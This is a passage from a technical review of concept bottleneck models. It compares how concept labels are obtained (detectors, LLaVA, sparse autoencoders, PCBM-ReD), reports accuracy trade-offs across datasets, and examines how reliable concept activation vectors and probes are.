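Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, object that language models can generate concepts that aren't visible, such as "loud music", and that scores trained on CLIP similarities often don't match the image. They replace the similarities with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a text description.

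A language model first lists visual concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. For each training image, the detector receives the concepts listed for that image's class and returns boxes, each with a concept name and a confidence. Srivastava and colleagues discard boxes below a confidence threshold. In each image, they label a concept 1 if a box for it remains and 0 otherwise. They then drop concepts that have no remaining box in any image, which removes "loud music" unless the detector mistakenly finds it in some image with enough confidence.

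A linear concept layer on the backbone then learns these labels. If *o* is the label and *p* is the probability that the layer assigns to the concept, the loss for one image and concept is

−*o* log *p* − (1 − *o*) log(1 − *p*)

The loss is small when *p* is close to the label. To vary the training data, Srivastava and colleagues also crop images to a randomly chosen box and keep only that box's concept as the label. They then train a sparse readout. Boxes work better for parts and objects than for properties of the whole picture, such as blurriness.

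The detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "curved beak" is listed for one species and not another, a bird of the other species gets the label 0 even if its beak is curved. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that learning a concept from such labels is almost the same as learning the class. They changed the procedure so that the detector searches every image for every concept. This removes the shortcut of learning the class instead of the concept, but for ImageNet it would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

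Instead of a detector, a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and replies in text, can supply the labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a simple version with the open model LLaVA. For each training image and concept, the builder asks LLaVA whether the image contains the concept and requests only "Yes" or "No". If the reply is neither, the builder asks again with a second prompt, and if that reply is also neither, the label is 0. The builder then trains a concept layer on the labels, freezes it, and fits a linear readout.

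This version has a similar problem, because the prompt begins with the image's class. Given the word "robin", LLaVA can reply "Yes" to "red breast" from general knowledge, even if the bird has its back to the camera. The labels then describe the typical robin, like the majority-vote labels that Koh and colleagues used for the bird dataset. Treating unclear replies as 0 adds another error, because it marks concepts as absent when LLaVA gave no clear answer.

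### Directions first, names afterwards

So far, the name of a concept has come first and the vector second. The backbone may not represent what the name describes, so De Santis and colleagues and others start from the directions that the backbone does use. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a few active units at a time. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, it computes

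*h* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*z* − *b*) + *b*_enc) and *ẑ* = *W*_dec *h* + *b*

where *z* is the embedding, *ẑ* is its reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

average of ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most entries of *h* at zero. Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in embedding space, and the matching entry of *h* measures how much of that direction the embedding contains. There are usually more directions than embedding dimensions. Training needs only embeddings, not labels or concept names.

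In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) turned this into a concept bottleneck. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of a large collection of web images. They named each direction after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words had the closest CLIP text embedding. The entries of *h* became the concept scores, and for each new task they had to train only a sparse linear readout.

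When Kim and colleagues fit a vector to striped images, they know what it should mean but not whether it works. A direction from an autoencoder has the opposite problem, because it helps to rebuild the embeddings but nobody knows what it means. If its highest scores all fall on photographs of zebras, it could stand for stripes, hoofed animals or dry grass. Giving it the wrong name doesn't change the readout's predictions, so the mistake can't be detected by measuring accuracy.

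Each direction is named after the closest of the 20,000 words, even when none of them fits. Rao and colleagues tested the names by showing people the highest-scoring images for a sample of concepts and asking whether the images had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. When a direction was less similar to its word, the name fitted less well and the images had less in common. Low similarity is therefore a useful warning. Rao and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary would help.

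Matching directions to words requires CLIP. For other models, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most common method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit and have a language model describe what they share. The names can then be whole phrases, but the inputs that activate the unit most strongly may not be typical of everything that activates it.

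The directions are not unique either. Rocchi and colleagues stress that many sets of directions rebuild the same embeddings equally well. Small changes to the sparsity, the number of directions or the starting values can produce very different sets with a similar reconstruction error. Two people who build on the same backbone could therefore end up with different concept lists, and they could not tell from the error which list is better.

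De Santis and colleagues respond by treating each name as "only a hypothesis". They show ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that do not to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and ask it for a short description that is not a class name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept, half of them from images that activate the unit. They train a new concept layer on these labels, with the same kind of loss as Srivastava and colleagues, and leave the autoencoder out of the final model. A wrong name matters less because the concept vector comes from images that GPT-4.1 judged to match the name. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

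The method still depends on GPT-4.1 to identify the concept. In De Santis and colleagues' skin-lesion model, a few minor concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone. They suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole, to show GPT-4.1 where the unit responded, slightly changed the skin's appearance and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

Autoencoders also find more concepts than a person can inspect. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a short list from such a pool. It trains an unrestricted classifier on the same backbone, finds images on which the bottleneck disagrees with that classifier, and adds the concept that best explains the disagreements. Someone still has to check the concept names, but there are fewer of them.

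### PCBM-ReD: rebuilding the embedding from words

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) presents PCBM-ReD, which uses an autoencoder to find concepts and CLIP's text encoder to represent them. The method's inputs are a frozen CLIP model, the task's training images and a description of the task. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings, with four times as many directions as the embedding has entries.
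2. For each direction, take the 20 images with the highest scores. A vision-language model describes each image, and a language model proposes ten concepts that the descriptions have in common.
3. Have the language model rate each concept from 1 to 10 for how visible it is and how well it separates the classes, and keep those above 6.
4. Choose a subset of the concepts. Starting from an empty list, keep adding the concept whose text vector most reduces the total squared error of rebuilding the image embeddings from the list. Skip any concept whose vector is an exact weighted sum of those already chosen.
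5. Write each image embedding as a weighted sum of the chosen text vectors plus a remainder, *z* = *a*₁*c*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*c*ₘ + ε. Discard the remainder ε and train a linear classifier on the sum.

The weights *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the concept scores. If *w* is the classifier's weight vector for a class, concept *j* contributes *a*ⱼ(*w* · *c*ⱼ) to that class's logit, so each decision still divides into named parts.

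The autoencoder's directions are used only to suggest concept names. CLIP's embedding of each listed concept's name then replaces the original direction, so a name that misdescribes that direction does not leave it in use under a false label. However, CLIP must represent the name properly, as it must for the ConceptNet words.

PCBM-ReD also replaces the separate scores of a PCBM with coordinates, which do not count the overlap between concept vectors twice. But each coordinate depends on which other concepts are on the list. Skipping concepts whose vectors are exact weighted sums of others does little to limit this dependence, because two vectors that point in almost the same direction still pass the test.

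Rebuilding image embeddings from text embeddings is also relevant to the modality gap. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) had already approximated image embeddings with weighted sums of concept-text embeddings. By its measure of the gap, these sums were about half as far from the class-name embeddings as the image embeddings were.

Gong and colleagues say that the decomposition should use only a few key concepts per image, but their implementation starts its search for the number of nonzero weights at 650, and the shared space of their default CLIP model has 768 dimensions. With so many weights, the sum can come very close to the original embedding, which helps explain why the model is about as accurate as a linear probe. An explanation that lists the top three concepts leaves out hundreds of smaller contributions. Shorter lists are possible, since accuracy on three datasets had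 nearly peaked at 300 concepts.

The top concepts for melanoma included "darker brown center" and "brownish-red patch and white surrounding area". A dermatologist would look for more specific signs, such as an atypical pigment network. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general models may struggle to describe skin tumours in the correct terms, and suggest using specialised models.

| Source of the concepts | What the builder trains | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
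|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors | Readout | CLIP places a word near the images that show the concept | Specialised terms, wording and the modality gap distort the scores |
| CLIP similarities | Concept layer and readout | A high similarity means that the concept is present | The layer copies CLIP's mistakes |
| Detector boxes | Concept layer and readout | The concept has a place in the image | Searching only for a class's own features gives away the class |
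| Yes-or-no replies | Concept layer and readout | The reply depends on what the image shows | The reply follows from the class name |
| Autoencoder directions | Autoencoder and readout | Each direction has one meaning that a person can name | The name is wrong, or another training run gives different directions |
| PCBM-ReD | Autoencoder and linear classifier | Text vectors can rebuild the image embedding | Each score depends on the rest of the list, and hundreds of concepts affect each decision |

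## How much accuracy does the bottleneck cost?

A bottleneck lowers accuracy when the embedding contains information about the class that the concept scores leave out. In the worked example, neither score depends on the third entry of the embedding, so lesions with the embeddings (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −2) get identical scores. If one lesion is malignant and the other benign, no readout can classify both correctly.

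*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, states that a concept list must capture everything in the input that bears on the class to avoid this loss. Otherwise, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through the scores. Adding concepts or using a more complex readout can recover the accuracy, but gives a person more to read. *Concept frustration* (2026) likewise warns that accuracy may fall below that of an unrestricted model when the task depends strongly on concepts missing from the list.

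The requirement is weaker if the benchmark is a linear probe. A probe with weight vector *w* uses only *w* · *z*. If *w* is a weighted sum of the concept vectors, a readout can compute the same number from the concept scores, so the bottleneck loses no accuracy compared with the probe. The concept vectors need to produce only one such direction when there are two classes, but may need to produce 99 when there are 100.

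### PCBM's results in 2022

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested PCBM on six tasks. They measured accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets and the bird dataset. For COCO-Stuff, where the model has to recognise 20 kinds of object, they used mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the model ranks images with an object above images without it. For the two skin-lesion datasets, they used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

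| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Metric | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 170 | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 170 | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 20 | 170 | mAP | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 112 | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 2 | 8 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
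| ISIC (skin) | 2 | 8 | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

PCBM performs comparably to the original model on HAM10000, the birds and COCO-Stuff. On CIFAR-10, however, the error rate doubles from 11.2% to 22.3%, and on ISIC, PCBM loses about a quarter of the original model's advantage over chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that PCBM achieves "comparable performance" on every dataset except CIFAR-100 and that it matches the original on both skin datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC.

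The two skin datasets show how much the backbone matters. Both models use the same network and the same eight concepts, but the model for ISIC loses five times as much accuracy. The network had been trained on HAM10000 to make the same diagnosis, so its embeddings of those images were probably already arranged by diagnosis, and a few directions were enough to predict it. The ISIC images came from another collection. Eight concepts are enough on HAM10000, but they may not be enough for diagnosing skin lesions in general.

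Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the 170 concepts used for CIFAR-100 are too coarse. The concepts came from a general collection and were not chosen to separate these 100 classes.

### Better concept lists

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then replaced the labelled concepts with text vectors for ConceptNet terms linked to each task's classes. Accuracy rose from 0.777 to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.520 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100, and mAP rose from 0.741 to 0.755 on COCO-Stuff. Each gain recovered roughly half of the performance lost to the bottleneck.

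The new lists were both longer and better suited to the tasks, so the experiment does not separate the effects of length and suitability. On CIFAR-10, though, the list grew only from 170 to 206 concepts, so suitability is the more likely reason there.

On the birds, PCBM lost accuracy even with a good list of concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a bottleneck with the joint scheme of Koh and colleagues, using the same 112 concepts, a linear readout and the same frozen ResNet18. It reached an accuracy of 0.629, compared with 0.588 for PCBM and 0.612 for the network's own classifier. The frozen features and the 112 concepts therefore allowed higher accuracy than PCBM achieved.

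The difference came from how the concept layer was trained. The jointly trained model had 112 concept labels for every training image, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it needed about 20 times as many labels as PCBM to reach similar accuracy. Some of the jointly trained model's advantage may also come from information leakage, which joint training makes possible.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) makes a similar comparison on ImageNet. With a frozen CLIP backbone and the same list of 4,589 concept names, PCBM reached 72.0% accuracy and Label-free CBM 75.5%. The difference must therefore come from the concept vectors and the way each method fits its readout.

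Sparsity can also reduce accuracy. The same study varied the sparsity penalty on the readout of another model, DCBM. With 2,048 concepts, a penalty ten times larger cut ImageNet accuracy to 48.6% but barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. A low score on a task with many classes may therefore be due to too strong a penalty, even if the concepts are adequate.

### The residual path

PCBM-h adds a second linear classifier that receives the whole embedding. Its logits are

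(*Ws* + *b*) + (*W*ᵣ*z* + *b*ᵣ)

The first bracket is the ordinary PCBM and the second is the residual path. The builder fits the PCBM, then fixes its concept vectors and readout and fits *W*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ to minimise the classification loss of the sum.

The order matters because both parts are linear in *z*. Since *s* = *D*⁻¹*Cz*, the logits can also be written as

(*WD*⁻¹*C* + *W*ᵣ)*z* + *b* + *b*ᵣ

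Only the sum in the bracket affects the predictions. If the builder fitted both parts at once without a penalty, the data could not determine how to divide that sum, and the residual path could account for all of it. Fitting the PCBM first lets the concepts explain as much as they can. It also keeps the PCBM's concept weights unchanged, so a user can drop the residual path and get the PCBM back.

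PCBM-h recovered between 76% (on ISIC) and 94% (on HAM10000) of the lost accuracy. This is unsurprising because *W*ᵣ is unrestricted, so PCBM-h can represent any linear probe on the embedding, and the "original model" is itself a linear probe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, COCO-Stuff and ISIC. The small remaining loss on those four datasets must come from the fitting, since no information is missing.

For the same reason, we can learn little about the concepts from PCBM-h's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, switching from labelled concepts to text concepts raised PCBM's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points but PCBM-h's by only 0.3, from 0.871 to 0.874.

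Yuksekgonul and colleagues hoped that the residual path would correct the prediction only where the concepts were not enough. To check, they sorted the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 predictions by the PCBM's confidence. When the PCBM was confident, PCBM-h nearly always predicted the same class with similar confidence. Most changes were to low-confidence predictions, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the changes corrected mistakes.

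PCBM-h's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 16 percentage points higher than PCBM's, so the residual path must change at least 16% of the predictions. The residual path also adds its output to every decision, even when the predicted class stays the same.

The listed concepts therefore no longer account for the full decision. For the lesion (3, 1, 2) in the worked example, the veil (1.8), the streaks (2.0) and the constants (−2.8) added up to 1.0, or a 73% probability of malignant. If a residual path adds −0.8 times the third entry of the embedding, or −1.6, the total falls to −0.6 and the probability to 35%. The model now classifies the lesion as benign, although the contributions of the veil and the streaks are unchanged and both favour malignant.

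The residual path can also counteract a listed concept. If *W*ᵣ contains a negative multiple of the veil vector, the veil has less influence than its weight suggests. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ from its weight in PCBM-h, and that the residual path may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The residual path also weakens edits, because information about a deleted concept can still affect the decision through the embedding.

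An alternative is to narrow the accuracy gap by adding more concepts. Res-CBM, a 2024 method, does this step by step to approximate the residual path, according to Gong and colleagues. In their comparison on 11 datasets, its accuracy averaged 83.4%, four percentage points below that of a linear probe.

### What the reproduction study confirmed

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the PCBM experiments. They had to write some missing code and found that the original work left out some details. Their results generally supported two of its three main claims, that PCBMs preserve the original model's performance and that they do not need a dataset with concept labels. The results did not support the third claim, that people can improve a PCBM by editing its concepts.

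Midavaine and colleagues also tried the method on sound, using AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to audio. They used UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise, and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of environmental sound.

| Model | UrbanSound8K accuracy | ESC-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM, text concepts | 0.558 | 0.280 |
| PCBM-h, text concepts | 0.603 | 0.280 |
| PCBM, concepts from examples | 0.411 | 0.400 |
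| PCBM-h, concepts from examples | 0.462 | 0.410 |

Midavaine and colleagues take these results as support for the performance claim. The UrbanSound8K results with text concepts do support it, but on ESC-50 the bottleneck lost 27 to 39 percentage points of accuracy and the residual path restored at most one. A path that receives the whole embedding ought to do better, so the fitting probably failed on ESC-50. A builder cannot rely on PCBM-h to recover the original accuracy without testing.

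### Results in 2026

Newer tests confirm that how much accuracy a PCBM loses depends heavily on the task. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares a linear probe with several bottlenecks, including a PCBM whose concept vectors come from labelled examples. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Linear probe | PCBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower102 | 99.39 | 98.94 | 97.93 |
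| Food101 | 93.05 | 92.20 | 91.70 |
| PACO-LVIS | 85.47 | 83.65 | 81.68 |
| CUB | 84.36 | 82.49 | 76.08 |
| Pascal-Part | 95.05 | 93.04 | 91.40 |
| CelebA | 39.07 | 34.02 | 33.56 |
| MonuMAI | 88.16 | 82.04 | 72.59 |
| FunnyBirds | 78.80 | 58.87 | 19.80 |

The PCBM loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on flowers and food but 20 points on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose species differ in their combinations of parts. Another bottleneck method in the comparison, PS-CBM, reached 80.40% on FunnyBirds, slightly more than the linear probe, so a bottleneck doesn't have to lose accuracy there.

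Gong and colleagues report the smallest average loss of accuracy, for PCBM-ReD. With a large CLIP model, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe. It was slightly more accurate than the probe on ImageNet and the bird dataset. Its largest loss was on HAM10000, where accuracy fell from 83.18% to 81.39% on a version of the task with seven diagnoses instead of two. With a smaller CLIP model, the averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset were 77.01% for the linear probe, 76.88% for PCBM-ReD, 71.31% for Label-free CBM and 68.04% for PCBM.

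Another of their experiments explains why the loss is so small. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image embedding with the text embeddings of the class names. Gong and colleagues classified images this way using PCBM-ReD's weighted sums of concept vectors in place of the image embeddings. The average accuracy was 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for the original embeddings. The concept scores evidently preserve almost everything in the embedding that matters for these classes.

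*AnyBottle* compares its bottleneck model with a two-layer network called the "teacher", the unrestricted classifier that guides the choice of concepts. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Difference from teacher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
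| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin) | 447 | −2.2 |

AnyBottle matches its teacher's accuracy on most of these datasets with far fewer concepts than the thousands in a typical automatically generated list. Skin lesions are again the hardest case, and accuracy there depends on whether the concepts suit the images. With an autoencoder trained only on general web images, the bottleneck was 12.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on the skin images reduced the gap to 2.2 points.

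**M-CBM.** Antonio De Santis, who also starts from autoencoder directions, is less optimistic. Engineers Ireland quotes him as saying, "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours." He and his colleagues report the results in their paper on learning bottlenecks from mechanistic explanations, where they call the model M-CBM. They limited the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's logit, ignoring signs. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three cover 96% of the total, so the count is three.

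| Task | Original network | M-CBM, NCC of 5 | M-CBM, average over NCCs of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, accuracy | 76.67% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| Skin lesions, accuracy | 79.37% | 72.75% | 75.51% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.37% | 70.14% | 71.54% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 76.15% | 72.18% | 73.64% |

M-CBM was more accurate than the other bottlenecks that De Santis and colleagues tested under the same limits. On ImageNet with an NCC of 5, for example, Label-free CBM reached 62.20%. M-CBM was still three to seven percentage points less accurate than the original network.

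### Why the 2026 results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from how many concepts each decision may use. PCBM-ReD typically uses at least 650 nonzero concept weights per image, while M-CBM's headline results allow about five contributing concepts per class. The effect is large for DN-CBM, the bottleneck of Rao and colleagues, which appears in both comparisons. With a CLIP ResNet50 backbone, its accuracy on the birds was 68.38% in the tests by Gong and colleagues but 38.21% when De Santis and colleagues limited the number of contributing concepts (NCC) to 5.

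De Santis and colleagues set this limit because a readout with enough concepts can recover the original accuracy even if the concepts are random words. A small loss in accuracy with hundreds of concepts per decision is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are sufficient. AnyBottle's results with 34 or 37 concepts are more informative, but they come from tasks with only ten classes. They also aren't directly comparable with NCC, which counts the concepts that contribute to a single decision, because AnyBottle's figures count the whole list. M-CBM's whole list for ImageNet has 2,648 concepts.

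The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the baseline. For the main comparison on 11 datasets, Gong and colleagues took their linear-probe results from earlier work that used CLIP's features before their projection into the space shared with text. PCBM-ReD uses the embeddings after that projection. Its small lead over the linear probe on ImageNet may therefore come from different features or training settings, and does not show that a bottleneck improves accuracy.

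AnyBottle's teacher and bottleneck use the same backbone but receive slightly different information. The teacher receives the average of the embeddings of all image patches, while the bottleneck receives each concept's highest score on any patch. The highest score can reflect a small detail that the average dilutes, which may help to explain why the bottleneck is more accurate than its teacher on flowers.

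Accuracy can vary between studies even without a bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% for a ResNet18 trained on the bird dataset, while De Santis and colleagues report 76.67% for a ResNet18 from the same public collection of trained models. This 15-point gap, which might come from differences in image preparation, is far larger than the 2.4 points that PCBM lost on this dataset.

The results are more consistent on skin lesions, where PCBM-ReD, AnyBottle and M-CBM are all less accurate than their baselines. Improving the match between concepts and their names can also reduce accuracy. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) modified DN-CBM to do this. People found the new concepts more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly.

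### Language models

*AnyBottle* also covers text classification with frozen Gemma models, Google's open language models. With a two-layer network as the teacher, 94 concepts gave 90.4% balanced accuracy on sorting news articles by topic, and 100 concepts gave 76.0% on identifying the role of sentences in medical abstracts, both within 0.2 percentage points of the teacher. For a different teacher, the answer was taken from a smaller Gemma model's next-word probabilities, without any training for the task. On news, the bottleneck matched this teacher but reached only 70.5% accuracy, while a linear probe on all the active autoencoder features of the same model reached 88.3%. On medical abstracts, the bottleneck beat the teacher by 16 percentage points but still reached only 43.8%, compared with 70.9% for the probe. Matching a teacher is therefore useful only if the teacher is good. These experiments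 involve choosing among a few labels, so they do not show how much a bottleneck would degrade a language model that writes text.

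## Do the learned directions stand for the concepts they are named after?

A concept vector can fail to represent its concept even when every label is correct. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes two ways this happens. Sometimes the backbone does not represent the concept in a form that a linear boundary can separate. The probe then does badly on held-out images, so the builder notices. In other cases, the probe learns features that usually accompany the concept, such as grass in photographs of horses. Its accuracy is then high, so the builder has no reason to suspect a problem.

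### When there is no single direction to find

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why a good classifier need not have a direction for every concept. In its example, a network classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Training pushes the network to make these four classes separable by flat boundaries, but not to make striped animals separable from the others in the same way.

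Suppose the embedding has two entries. The first is positive for cats and negative for hoofed animals, and the second is positive for green surroundings and negative for dry ones. Tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear classifier can tell the four animals apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction for stripes.

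Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region. They train an SVM whose boundary can curve around clusters of examples, and count the concept as present on one side of that boundary. They report that such regions describe how concepts are spread through real networks substantially more accurately than flat boundaries do. A bottleneck could use this SVM's output as a concept score, but the whole model would then no longer be equivalent to a linear probe.

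### A hundred images do not fix the direction

In a real embedding with hundreds or thousands of entries, a probe would separate 50 striped animals from 50 plain ones whether or not its direction stood for stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset on a late layer of a ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each probe. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable.

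Their probes used logistic regression without a penalty, which has no best solution in this situation. Once a boundary separates the examples, scaling up all the weights always makes the observed labels more probable, so the weights grow without end. Only their direction can settle, and the optimiser affects which direction that is. Plain gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest gap, as an SVM does. Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, converges to a noticeably different solution.

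A penalty removes this ambiguity, but the vector then depends on the penalty's strength. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ridge regression, which fits labels of +1 and −1 by least squares and penalises the squared weights. When both sides have the same number of images and the penalty is very strong, the ridge vector points in almost the same direction as the difference of means. A weaker penalty lets the vector turn towards the direction that best separates the training images. The angles that *FastCAV* reports between the difference of means and the SVM vector show that this turn can be large.

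### How steady the vector is

Images that show a concept are scarce, but random counterexamples cost almost nothing. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out what a builder gains by using more of them. They keep the concept images fixed, draw *N* random images and fit a logistic regression with a penalty. If β_N is the resulting vector and β_∞ is the vector it approaches as *N* grows, they prove that

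√*N* (β_N − β_∞)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix. Under a further technical condition, the variance of the vector, summed over all its entries, therefore falls roughly as 1/*N*. Ten times as many random images give about a tenth of the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for SVMs and the difference of means.

The proof for logistic regression makes four assumptions:

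- The random embeddings surround the average concept embedding, so that some fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant falls in step with the growing imbalance between concept images and random images.
- β_N does approach some fixed vector.
- Extreme embeddings are rare enough, which is always true if the activations are bounded.

Assuming that β_N approaches a fixed vector does much of the work. The theorem adds how fast it gets there.

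Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on images, tables, text and combined image–text models, with *N* between 10 and 300. They fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to the measured variance, where *b* is the part that adding random images cannot remove. The table uses their curves for an intermediate layer of a ResNet50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". If the variance fell exactly as 1/*N*, it would be 30 times smaller at *N* = 300 than at *N* = 10.

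| Method | Fitted variance | At *N* = 10 | At *N* = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

Using more random images barely helped the SVM, the kind of classifier that PCBM uses. The SVM code in this test trains by small random steps, which may cause part of the remaining instability, so an SVM solved exactly might do better. For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as the budget allows.

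Keeping the concept images fixed leaves out another source of variation. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the full covariance as

Σ₊/*n*₊ + Σ₋/*n*₋

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of images with and without the concept, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the two groups of embeddings spread. With 50 concept images, the term Σ₊/50 remains however many random images the builder adds. If both groups spread equally, going from 50 random images to an unlimited supply only halves the variance.

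Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept images. Using more images generally made the vector steadier, but they warn that a larger set "can still be semantically poor". Their theorem also does not imply that β_∞ is the right direction. If 45 of the 50 horse photographs show a meadow, adding random images makes the vector converge to a mixture of horse and meadow. The repeated runs that Kim and colleagues use to reject meaningless vectors would not reveal this problem either, because the meadows in the concept images affect every run.

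### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can perform using accompanying features alone. They used the same 148 objects, each of which appears in at least 150 Broden images and covers at least 1% of the picture.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as showing one.
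3. Train a new probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with a horse and 100 without.

According to the labels, none of the images used to train the new probe shows a horse. Averaged over the 148 objects, probes trained this way still classified 74% of the test images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

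Ordinary vectors were also similar to their false-positive counterparts, with a mean cosine of 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, by which they mean features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it. The images they generated to match the "car" vector as closely as possible contained vegetation and pieces of road. Subtracting the part of the vector that lay along its false-positive counterpart made these features much fainter.

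The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy. The new probe was trained on images selected using the ordinary one, and both used the same 50 counterexamples, so they were bound to be somewhat similar. The scenery also may not have caused the false positives. A cow misclassified as a horse has legs, fur and a similar build, so a vector learned from cows may capture part of what a horse looks like. The experiment shows that an accuracy of 74% is not enough to conclude that a probe has detected the concept, but it does not show that three quarters of a probe's success comes from backgrounds.

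### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde and colleagues call a classifier's weight vector a filter and the difference of means a pattern. A filter predicts the label *t* from the embedding *z*. A pattern does the reverse and predicts the embedding from the label, by choosing the vector *h* that minimises the average of

‖*z* − *th* − *b*‖²

For yes-or-no labels, the best pattern *h* is proportional to the difference between the mean embeddings of examples with and without the concept. A pattern describes how the embedding changes when the concept appears, which is what people usually mean by a concept's direction.

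Changing the units of one entry of the embedding shows how the pattern and the classifier's vector differ. Suppose the concept affects only the first entry, and we multiply that entry by 1,000. The concept's effect becomes 1,000 times larger, and the pattern grows with it. A classifier needs only a thousandth of its former weight on that entry to make the same decisions, so its vector turns away from the concept's axis. Rescaling all entries to a common range before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people usually skip this step.

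Patterns cope well with noise that has nothing to do with the concept, because it averages out. Features that accompany the concept do not average out. Let *p* be the change in the embedding caused by a horse and *q* the change caused by grass. If 90% of the horse images and 30% of the other images show grass, the difference of means is

*p* + (0.9 − 0.3)*q* = *p* + 0.6*q*

If *p* and *q* have equal length and are perpendicular, this vector is 31 degrees away from the horse direction, and more images with the same proportions will not bring it closer. A classifier can do better if it has enough images of horses without grass and of grass without horses, because relying on grass increases its error on those images.

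The results of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fit this account. As they raised the number of training images from 10 to 250 per side, the classifier probes kept getting more accurate, but the pattern vectors did not. They explain that if 99 of 100 horse images contain grass, the one image without it barely changes an average. They recommend patterns when examples are scarce and classifiers when there are plenty.

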